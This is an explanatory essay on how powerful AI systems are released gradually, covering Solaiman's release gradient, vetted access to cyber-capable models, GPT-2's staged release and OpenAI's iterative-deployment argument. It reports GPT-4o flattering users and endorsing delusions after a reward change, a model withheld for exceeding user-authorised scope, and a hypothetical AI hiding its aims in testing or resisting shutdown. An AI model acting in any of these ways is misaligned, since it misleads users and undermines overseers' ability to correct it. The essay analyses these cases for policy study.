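# How powerful general AI should be introduced: accounts of gradual deployment, human guidance and readiness

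## What gradual introduction means and what it is meant to achieve

In a gradual introduction, a developer, or sometimes a government, gives more people access to a powerful AI system or loosens its limits over time instead of opening it to everyone at once. OpenAI's release of the text generator GPT-2 in 2019 is an early example, and by the autumn of 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each temporarily withheld a leading model from the public. Developers and their critics disagree about who should get access first, how long the steps should last and who should decide. Some critics would rather slow the development of the systems than access to them.

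Google faced the choice in September 2026, when it announced its model Gemini 4 Argon. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports Google's claim that Argon can find critical software flaws, confirm that they are real and repair them without human help. The security company Wiz had used it to find a flaw in software used by hospitals around the world. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and earlier models had missed it. An attacker with the same model could presumably have found it too. Google first gave Argon to a vetted group of cyber defenders, who receive a version without guardrails against hacking, and told developers, businesses and consumers to wait. In AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, argued that a model this capable could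 be released safely only through "a phased approach".

### The basic terms

Argon is general-purpose AI, a term the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) is more contested. The report defines it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, while OpenAI, in a 2023 statement of its plans, used it for systems "generally smarter than humans". A company could claim to have met one definition and not the other, so the label is a poor guide to who should have access to what. Argon's danger to hospitals comes from one skill, regardless of what the model is called.

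A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given date, and it loses the title when better ones overtake it. Deployment means putting a system to real use, which can start well before the public hears of it. Argon agents had already applied memory optimisations across Google's own data centres, Help Net Security reports, freeing more than 300 TiB. That is internal deployment. At the other end stands general availability, the point at which any ordinary customer can use the system. Customers at that point usually get it with safeguards, measures that make the model refuse, block or report dangerous uses. (Google's "guardrails" are safeguards in this sense.)

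Open-weight models are different because anyone who downloads the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can run the model without its developer. Bengio and colleagues point out that releasing weights cannot be undone and that users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A developer who plans to publish weights therefore has to take every precaution before release.

### Solaiman's gradient of release

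*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out the usual classification of ways to release an AI system, with six levels ranging from keeping it secret to giving everything away. Solaiman developed the classification at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What an outsider can do | Example |
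|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; outsiders may not know that the system exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More at each planned step | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Type in requests and read the results on the maker's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API (a channel for other software) | Build the model into programs, sometimes adapt it | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the model on their own machines | Meta's OPT-175B |
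| Fully open | Inspect and reuse everything, including training data | BLOOM |

Each step down the table lets outside researchers audit more and leaves the developer with less control. Solaiman sees risks at the closed end too. A closed process leaves power with the few companies rich enough to build such systems, and it shuts out people who might notice that a system works badly for their group. She separates access to the model from access to related material, such as test results, training data and code, so a company can give wide access to some of these while restricting others.

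Staged release is the only one of the six that describes movement over time rather than a position. OpenAI staged GPT-2 by size, publishing four successively larger versions over nine months. Other developers could stage by openness. A person interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested publishing research papers first, then an API, then the weights. Bengio and colleagues describe staging by user, in which the developer releases the model to progressively larger groups. All of these depend on the developer keeping control of what it has not yet released. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days into the first stage.

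Vetted access, which Solaiman calls gating, limits a model to people or organisations whose identity and purpose somebody has checked. It can be combined with hosted, API or downloadable release. It works best when the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can then watch for misuse and withdraw access. Downloads are harder to gate. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes letting only credentialed researchers download certain frontier models, much as the UK Biobank admits only approved users to its medical data. Solaiman had earlier warned that researchers share things with one another and that a company cannot see whether an approved user has passed the weights on. One careless user could therefore make the weights available to everybody, though Solaiman still considers gating a useful barrier.

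In Solaiman's scheme, the developer decides where on the gradient a system goes. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes tiers that regulators would run, with users sorted by purpose, from learning to frontier work. Governments have already helped decide who gets access. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* that in June 2026 OpenAI opened its model GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners that the US government had approved.

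### Four things that people call "gradual"

Besides staged release, gradual introduction can mean iterative deployment: releasing a series of increasingly capable systems so that developers and the public learn from each before the next. OpenAI's Astra models form such a series. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model was not good enough at staying within the scope of what users had authorised, and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. In this case, OpenAI learned from GPT-6.1 Astra without releasing it to the public.

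In a staged release, the model can stay the same while the list of users grows. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to selected customers of its access tier for authorised security work. OpenAI planned to extend it to all approved customers of that tier over the following weeks.

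"Gradual" can also refer to autonomy, meaning how much people let a system do before they check it. At the cautious end, a person reviews and approves each action before the system carries it out, which Bengio and colleagues call having a human in the loop. With Google's Argon model, the amount of checking differs by task. Google says the model can patch security flaws without human help. But when Argon agents rewrote more than 800,000 lines of code for the core of its Fuchsia operating system, Google put the result through audits, testing and review before any production use.

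Diffusion, the spread of a technology through use, may be slow even when nobody restricts it, and AI has spread unevenly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more. In some countries over half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. These figures will have changed since.

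These four processes can run at different speeds. A company can release a series of models and still make each one available to the whole public on its first day. A clinic can have access to a program for a year without ever opening it. Slowing one process also need not slow the others. For example, checking who the customers of a hacking model are does not determine how much authority they give it. So if someone claims that society will have time to adjust because AI is arriving gradually, the claim is hard to assess until they say which of the four processes will be slow.

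### What a delay is for

The reasons developers give for holding a model back call for different people and different lengths of time. The most modest reason is to find faults. A small group of testers can expose malfunctions before millions of people encounter them, and the developer can often fix them alone. Even this may take a while if the faults lie in how people use the system. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

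A delay can also let defenders act before attackers have the same tool. Google DeepMind (2026) limited its model Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners in order to give defenders a head start. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) works this idea out under the name of differential access, which means shaping access so that defenders gain more than attackers do. Its authors propose three settings:

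- for low-risk capabilities, promote access widely;
- for medium-risk ones, manage it through identity checks and controls on what each user can do;
- for the most dangerous, deny it by default and admit only a few defenders.

The authors argue that even the strictest setting should leave some defenders with access. Attackers may use open models just behind the frontier, steal a better one or build their own, and defenders without comparable tools are then worse off than before. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available for defensive work the "adaptation buffer". It runs from when people know that a dangerous capability is coming to when it becomes widely available.

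Training people to use an AI system takes longer than giving them access to it. *Asymmetry by Design* notes that many defenders lack the staff and expertise to use AI security tools that are already on sale. Institutions and laws probably take even longer to adapt. OpenAI argued in 2023 that a gradual transition gives policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. It added that a gradual transition also lets people work out collectively what they want from AI while the stakes are still fairly low.

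That last purpose conflicts with giving defenders a head start. OpenAI's argument depends on people experiencing for themselves what the systems do well and badly, which the public can't do when only a few dozen security teams have access. A developer can pursue both aims, but the same restriction can't serve both at once. For instance, it might release a weaker model to everyone and reserve the stronger one for defenders, but the public would then base its opinions on the weaker model.

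Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude Mythos Preview to the public in spring 2026 did much more to help software makers fix their products than to help hospitals prepare. The model can find and exploit software flaws, so Anthropic first gave it to a limited group under the name Project Glasswing, which gave makers of widely used software time for repairs. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*, Sha Edathumparampil, chief digital officer of Baptist Health South Florida, observed that healthcare appeared to be missing from the list of partners. He explained that hospitals cannot easily catch up later because they rely on old systems and other companies' software, cannot easily switch off a network that clinicians are using, and have thin margins and long purchasing procedures that keep new security tools out of reach.

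Hospitals did benefit indirectly. UNC Health was working with suppliers preparing updates based on their work with the new models, and it had begun warning clinical teams of maintenance at shorter notice than usual. But a supplier's fix protects a hospital only once the hospital has installed it, and the months that Anthropic gave programmers did not by themselves speed up installation.

Adding every hospital to the list would have carried its own risk. TechTarget's *Health-ISAC* describes a bulletin in which the Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center cited Cobalt Strike, a program that security teams use to simulate break-ins. Criminals have abused it since 2012, including against healthcare organisations, and a joint effort made real headway against them only in 2023. Google later took a middle course. Its vetted programme for cyber models covers healthcare among other critical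 services, but participants must restrict access to their internal security staff, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. This answers Edathumparampil's complaint about the partner list but does not change the maintenance windows or the margins.

### Five questions, and what counts as readiness

"Gradual" can mean many things, so it helps to ask the same questions about every case. These are the questions, with the answers for Argon at its announcement.

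1. Who gets access first? Vetted cyber defenders outside Google, and Google's own teams.
2. What does the developer hold back? The whole model from everybody else, and the version without cyber guardrails from the general market even after the wider release.
3. What is the time for? Google adjusts its safeguards with testers' feedback while defenders look for flaws.
4. What ends the stage? Google spoke of feedback and stronger safeguards, but the reports by AFP and Help Net Security contain neither a date nor a pass mark.
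5. What evidence shows that anyone became better prepared? The discovery of the hospital flaw is some evidence. Google did not say, however, whether anyone had repaired it.

The fifth question is the hardest, partly because "readiness" can mean many things. Here it means the ability to use a system well and to withstand its misuse or failure, and it differs at each level.

A user is ready when they get better results with the system than without it and notice when it is wrong. Noticing errors matters because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Course attendance doesn't measure either ability, but a trial comparing people's work with and without the system can measure both, provided it includes cases in which the system errs.

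A profession such as medicine is ready when its members in general, not just one skilled doctor, share standards for when to rely on an AI system and when to check it, know who is responsible for a mistake, and can teach all this to newcomers.

*Asymmetry by Design* offers a starting point for judging an institution's readiness: it rates defenders by how securely they can use AI and by how much others depend on them. Many people depend on a hospital, but its ability to use AI securely is often low. An outsider could measure its readiness through things such as how fast it installs a repair and whether it can keep treating patients when a system fails. Preparation is easier to find than this kind of proof. For example, Hughes (2026), in *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*, reported that CHAI, the Coalition for Health AI, had set up a group to write playbooks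 that would help organisations defend against frontier models and use them. A playbook is sensible, but it becomes evidence of readiness only when a hospital has followed it in a drill or an attack and done better as a result.

A society's readiness includes what Bengio and colleagues call resilience, the ability to resist shocks, absorb them, recover and adapt. Against AI-assisted cyberattacks, that might mean stronger logins, networks that can isolate an infected part, offline backups and a duty to report incidents. They found little concrete evidence of how well most such measures work against harms from AI. The World Economic Forum asked 409 people in 57 countries how prepared they thought their countries were for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but the answers measure confidence, which may be high even in an unprepared country.

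## The release of GPT-2 in four stages, 2019

GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI trained it on eight million web pages only to predict the next word, and the largest version could turn an opening sentence into a page of mostly coherent prose. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019), the model produced a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

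OpenAI nevertheless withheld that version because it worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. People already did these things, but a text generator could make them much cheaper. OpenAI published only the smallest of the four versions, without the training data or training code. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped to limit how many did so at first.

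The February announcement contained no schedule for releasing the rest. OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" only in May, when it released the next larger model. OpenAI measured a model's size by its number of parameters, also called weights.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
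| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A legal agreement for sharing models and a first report on social effects |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and the final report |

### How OpenAI used the nine months

The final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), explains that OpenAI wanted time to study each model before deciding about the next. The company also hoped that other researchers would use the time to work against misuse, and that the public would become a little more skeptical of what it read. Irene Solaiman, who then worked at OpenAI, later drew up the gradient of release.

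OpenAI gave four outside institutions access to the larger models before releasing them to the public. Cornell University studied whether people believed the output, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined its use by extremists, the University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection. OpenAI negotiated terms with its partners at length and published a generic version of the agreement for other developers to reuse. Under that agreement, a partner could use the model only for approved research, could not pass it on, and had to report progress every four weeks. It also had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. These conditions made a leak less likely, but they also let OpenAI choose who studied its models and block publication of their findings, though only on safety grounds.

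Negotiating each agreement separately was slow. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models, as some genetics databases do. However, each additional partner increases the risk of a leak.

During the staged release, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It sorted potential abusers by skill into curious amateurs, programmers who might build a spam tool, and state-backed groups. It could observe the first two fairly easily. State-backed groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse the model, but OpenAI acknowledged that it could not devote significant resources to tracking them.

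### A small gain in credibility as a reason to release

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her co-author Miles McCain designed the survey most relevant to the last release. OpenAI used each of the three larger models to generate 300 stories from the first sentence of a single *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray material such as advertisements, but nobody picked out the best stories. For each model, 200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the three ratings into a credibility score out of 10.

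The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 on average, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The last increase, of 0.19 points, was not statistically significant. When OpenAI announced the November release, it said this small increase made it more inclined to publish the full model. This reasoning is about marginal risk. Anyone who wanted to deceive people could already download the 774-million-parameter model, so the question was how much the full model would add.

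The survey answers only part of that question. Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become significant with more respondents. They also found that the full model's advantage lay mainly in its best stories, with 19 readers giving it perfect marks on all three ratings, against 14 for the next size down. That advantage matters to a propagandist who generates fifty articles and posts the best one, though an automated spammer might care about average quality instead. The survey also covered only one news story, so it provides little evidence about phishing or impersonation.

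Judging a release only against the previous one has a further weakness, because a developer could take many small steps, each harmless compared with the last, and end up a long way from the start. The credibility score rose by 0.84 between the 355-million-parameter model and the full one, and OpenAI published no score at which it would have stopped. In August OpenAI had reported an earlier Cornell survey in which 72% of one group found GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles. In the same post that announced the release of the 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI said that such results made it more cautious about releasing models. The evidence clearly informed its decisions, but it is hard to say what result would have changed them.

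### Propaganda and detection

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-2 on writings from four extremist ideologies. Each model produced text that mostly matched the vocabulary and themes of its sources. Their test shows that GPT-2 could generate propaganda, but not that extremists would use it or that anyone would find the results persuasive.

Fine-tuning also made the text harder to detect. The Middlebury team tested Grover, a news generator from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington that can also detect machine-written text, and found that it missed most of the fine-tuned text in a small sample. But it rarely misclassified human writing as machine-written, so an investigator could become suspicious of a group of accounts if Grover flagged even one or two per cent of their posts.

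OpenAI's own detectors reached accuracies in the low to mid 90s, and the strongest identified text from the full model about 95% of the time. In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in everyday use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. On a platform with a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds would catch 9,500 machine posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. About five of every six flagged posts would therefore be human-written, compared with about one in eleven at 99.9% accuracy.

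OpenAI concluded that platforms should also rely on human judgment and on metadata, such as how quickly an account writes and how many accounts share an internet address. Solaiman and colleagues cite an experiment in which a tool that highlights statistically unusual words raised untrained readers' accuracy from 54% to 72%. This is the best evidence from the period that people could become better prepared. But nobody measured whether the public had grown more sceptical between February and November, and the Cornell survey could not have shown this because it compared models rather than dates.

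### Why was there so little misuse?

By November OpenAI had found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no incidents of misuse and no sign that anyone was writing the code needed to do it. It gave these findings as one of its reasons for releasing the full model.

No misuse was visible after OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter model in May or the 774-million-parameter model in August. Staging may still have prevented misuse, but only if someone wanted to abuse GPT-2 and needed the full version to do it. OpenAI published its findings on the day it released the full model, so they could not cover how people used that model after its release.

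The fear may instead have been mistaken, or at least early. Those who discussed misuse showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI found that the model still needed a lot of human supervision to produce consistently convincing messages. It concluded that low-skilled abusers were a less immediate threat than it had thought. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, later leaned towards the view that the fear was early. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him comparing the episode to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

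Misuse may also have happened without OpenAI noticing. The company watched public forums, where skilled groups have little reason to discuss their plans, and it knew that several governments had experimented with language models such as GPT-2. Victims might not have noticed either. Some of the Cornell respondents suspected "fake news", but none indicated that a machine had written what they read.

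The evidence on amateurs fits the idea that the fear of misuse was premature better than the idea that staged release prevented it. It settles very little about governments. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare GPT-2 with a similarly capable model that its developer published in full on the first day, with the same monitoring, the same definition of misuse fixed in advance, and roughly as much publicity. Grover is unsuitable because its makers also released it in stages. CTRL, which the software company Salesforce released in 2019, comes closer, but users could steer it more easily than GPT-2, so any difference in misuse might come from the design rather than the release. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that nobody yet knew how to compare the potential for misuse of two models with different strengths.

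### Other researchers build their own

Replication provided the closest available comparison between releasing the full model and withholding it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a similar model that month, partly to show that they could. Over the next three months, OpenAI still saw no significant move towards misuse. This is some evidence that withholding the full model prevented little harm in those months, though it depends on OpenAI's imperfect monitoring.

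OpenAI did not know how soon to expect competitors, because laboratories keep unpublished work private and it mostly could not find out how far replication efforts had got. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a dissertation based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, Shevlane argues that existing scientific practice makes new controls on sharing precarious. GPT-2 illustrates the problem, since any one group could end the delay for everybody by releasing a similar model. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI said it was completing the stages anyway to give the field a full test case.

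Cohen argued that the delay slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), he called large language models the best available tools for spotting their own output. OpenAI's results support him only partly. Its best detector used a different kind of model, one that does not generate text, and in May OpenAI had given researchers about 250,000 sample texts per model and setting. Defenders could therefore start work without the withheld weights, but they could not fine-tune the full model themselves, and fine-tuning had defeated Grover.

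### Publicity, and the argument of 2025

Some critics suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had given a few journalists access to the model but refused it to academic researchers, and had published a list of dangers without rigorously assessing them. Headlines about a robot apocalypse followed. EFF also rejected OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the phrase means keeping a flaw secret until the maker has fixed it, but no manufacturer could fix people's willingness to believe fake news.

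The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that AI could progress sustainably only if developers considered how people would misuse their models. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had achieved little because the model was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent.

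OpenAI's motives are hard to establish, and a company can both want attention and be worried about misuse. The effect of the publicity is clearer. The way OpenAI announced the danger seems to have attracted some of the people it was worried about. Solaiman and colleagues saw talk of misuse on forums and believed that press coverage had prompted it. This talk had declined by mid-May.

OpenAI returned to the argument in March 2025, writing in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect AGI to arrive as a sudden leap. On that view, the only way to prepare is to practice by treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI said was how it had approached GPT-2. It now expected continuous progress and preferred to learn by releasing systems.

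Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes his reply that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He denied that a belief in sudden AGI had influenced the release. Brundage had helped to write both the May update and the final report, so he was defending his own work.

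The documents from 2019 mostly support him. OpenAI justified its decision by citing spam, impersonation and fake news, which are dangerous whether AGI arrives suddenly or slowly. But he makes the process sound more planned than it was, since OpenAI announced the stages only in May. OpenAI's talk of practice also has some support. Clark told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that a field hoping to build AGI would need many examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating them. However, people can practice for a gradual change as well as a sudden one.

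Whether the caution was excessive depends on what OpenAI could have known in February 2019. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports Brundage's view that many safety experts had appreciated the care, given the information available then. OpenAI could not have recalled the weights after releasing them, whereas the developers of 2026 could withdraw access to their restricted models, so a short delay made sense while the risk was unclear. The case for continuing the delay weakened once others had published comparable models.

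Brundage's larger worry was that if a feared harm fails to appear, a company may conclude that the fear was foolish and demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it delays anything again. Clark drew a different lesson. *gpt2 five years on* quotes him as saying that he would now prefer a few policies that are good in any future to a confident bet on one predicted risk. By that standard, OpenAI's advice to platforms to watch how accounts behave was safer than withholding the weights, because it works against any text generator and human propagandists.

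## OpenAI's case for learning by releasing

After GPT-2, OpenAI moved towards iterative deployment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for it in early 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, and the company did so again two years later in *How we think about safety and alignment*.

### Five premises and an exit clause

OpenAI did not number the steps of its argument, but it needs five premises:

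1. Progress is continuous. The first AGI will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.
2. Lessons carry over. What developers learn from one system helps them make the next one safe.
3. Use reveals what tests miss. Most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, so developers have to watch people use it.
4. Society adapts through experience. People, lawmakers and institutions adjust to AI by living with it.
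5. The early stakes are low. Mistakes with weak systems are small enough to correct.

If all five premises hold, a developer should release each system as it is built and learn from it. Waiting to release one very powerful system would leave the developer, in OpenAI's phrase, with "one shot to get it right". The premises depend on each other. For example, if capability jumps, old lessons may not fit the new system, and if the stakes are high, mistakes do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn, however instructive they are.

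OpenAI did not claim that the stakes would stay low. It wrote in 2023 that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, for instance if releases helped malicious people or sped up an unsafe race between developers. In that case it would "significantly change" its plans around continuous deployment. In 2025 OpenAI listed some narrower things it might do with a model that was too risky for ordinary release:

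- test it in secure, controlled settings;
- deploy it only in constrained environments;
- limit it to trusted users;
- release tools or technologies that the AI has developed, and keep the AI itself.

Under the last option, a company might sell a drug its model designed without letting anyone else use the model. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to trusted users in 2026.

OpenAI usually gives almost everyone early access and holds back only the model it is still working on. Between releases, it watches how people use the current model. But each stage ends when the next model is ready, and neither post includes a test of whether schools, employers or lawmakers have adapted to the current one.

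### The over-flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI traced the fault to training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains its chat models partly by having them write answers, scoring the answers and making high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which people sometimes use to reward agreement. This signal and other changes had looked like improvements individually, but OpenAI believes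 that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The automated tests before release generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy, even though its published rules for its models discourage it. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users. A small number of ordinary users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' unease and launched the update.

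The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) recounts that by the weekend people were posting examples of inappropriate praise, and VentureBeat (2025) described reports of the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday.

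Public use exposed a fault that the tests had missed, as OpenAI's argument predicts. But the trial with a small number of users was also real use, and its results were misleading. People asked for their opinion one at a time seem to have enjoyed the flattery, while people comparing screenshots online could see that the model praised almost anything. The company's own testers had also noticed something, so OpenAI failed partly because of how it weighed the evidence it already had.

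OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to block releases over behaviour problems if necessary, and to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update prominently because it expected people to notice little difference. It also learned that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, which it could hardly have learned from a laboratory test.

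This fault was easy to catch, however. A slightly less flattering model might have kept winning approval without drawing complaints. Harm that builds up over months is even harder to see, because someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may be one of its most satisfied users. A *New York Times* article about people whom chatbot conversations had sent "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode. OpenAI admitted that it had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, which a weekend of monitoring would not show.

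### If capability jumps

Altman sent a draft of the 2023 post to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. In comments he later published, Soares doubted that progress would stay continuous. He expected sharp changes that had little to do with how companies released their products, and he did not think deploying a series of weak systems would smooth them out.

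OpenAI could correct GPT-4o because the model did nothing to prevent it. A far more capable system with bad aims might hide them during testing or resist being shut down. Its developers would face that problem for the first time with a system already able to deceive or resist them, and years of rolling back chatbots would have prepared them poorly.

Altman partly shared the expectation, writing in the same 2023 post that even if the transition to AGI started slowly, its final stages would probably go quickly because AI might accelerate its own development. Continuity is therefore least certain in those final stages, when OpenAI would need it most.

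OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that lessons from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It responded by layering safeguards, so that all of them would have to fail before anything went wrong, and by looking for safety methods that improve as models do. For example, it had used its o1 model's reasoning ability to improve the model's own alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend. OpenAI hoped this approach would extend to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, but acknowledged that nobody had proved it would.

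Soares also pointed out that developers can learn from a model without releasing it, such as by studying its internal workings. He thought that if capabilities had stopped advancing in early 2023, researchers would still have had many years of safety work to do on the models that already existed. OpenAI had already written, however, that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. That is a reason to build capable models, but it does not by itself show that the public needs access to them.

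The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered a better defence of release in a November 2025 interview. He could not think of another engineering field where people had made a product safe mostly by thinking about it. Aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became more reliable because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. His argument seems right for faults that appear first in a mild form, as flattery did. But engineers can ground other aircraft after a crash, and Soares was worried about a failure that would leave nobody able to do the equivalent.

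### Does releasing buy time or use it up?

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) that a company that believed OpenAI's claim about social adaptation would release one model, wait until society had fully adapted and researchers had learned all they could, and only then release another. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, had helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within a few months. Nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of these. In his view, OpenAI was gradual only compared with a company that did all its research in secret and released the results at once.

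Alexander further argued that even if a chatbot is harmless, releasing it can do damage by speeding up the arrival of dangerous AI. In 2022, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected superintelligence around 2043. By the time he wrote, they expected it in 2031, which left alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty. He suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, and the shift in their forecast does not show how much of it OpenAI caused.

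Alexander had not asked OpenAI for its reasons, so he worked out three arguments that its supporters might make for moving fast:

- Careful developers should keep their lead over careless ones now and spend it later, when they can slow down to study AI that is actually dangerous.
- If researchers find the efficient methods early, further progress will require bigger computers, which are slow to build and hard to hide. If they don't, a future AI might find those methods itself and improve very suddenly.
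- An early system may do something frightening but limited. The sooner that happens, the more time governments and companies may have to respond before the truly dangerous systems arrive.

Altman wrote in his post that many people at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then develop slowly, partly because less unused computing power would be available to speed it up.

Alexander was sceptical of all three. Leads had not lasted, because other companies had comparable products within months of OpenAI's language models and its image generator DALL-E. Alignment researchers told him they already had as much work as they could handle with existing models. And each argument works only if companies become more careful later, when their products are most valuable.

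His answer about leads is convincing, and the groups that reproduced GPT-2 in 2019 are further evidence for it. The argument about an early warning is harder to dismiss, but it works only if people respond well to the warning. Some of his case also concerns research more than release, since a company that trained ever stronger models in private would bring dangerous AI closer too. Release adds publicity, which attracts investors and competitors, so a lot depends on how fast OpenAI's rivals would have moved without ChatGPT, and nobody can test that.

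In 2023 Altman wrote that developers might need to slow down at critical points so that society could adapt. He later sounded less concerned about giving people time. In an interview with the investment firm a16z, reported by Windows Central, he said that people and societies were much more adaptable than expected, and that he expected "some bad stuff to happen" as it had with earlier technologies. This adaptability is weak support for a policy meant to prepare people beforehand, even though they may well recover from a harm they did not foresee.

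### Who decides that the stakes have risen?

Whether a release is low-stakes depends partly on how many people use it. A fault can be minor in most conversations and still be serious across the whole service. For illustration, if the GPT-4o update had seriously harmed only one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, that would have been 5,000 people.

The larger difficulty is knowing when to use the exit clause. Alexander compared OpenAI to an oil company that promises to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat. Such a company might wait for proof that never comes, while profiting from every year of delay. Soares found the draft's clause too vague to understand. The published version refers specifically to plans "around continuous deployment", but it still does not give a threshold or name anyone who would decide.

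OpenAI had been more specific in its charter, where it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. It suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Alexander welcomed this, but asked who would judge the odds and which projects would count. He wanted OpenAI to publish firmer triggers before it needed them.

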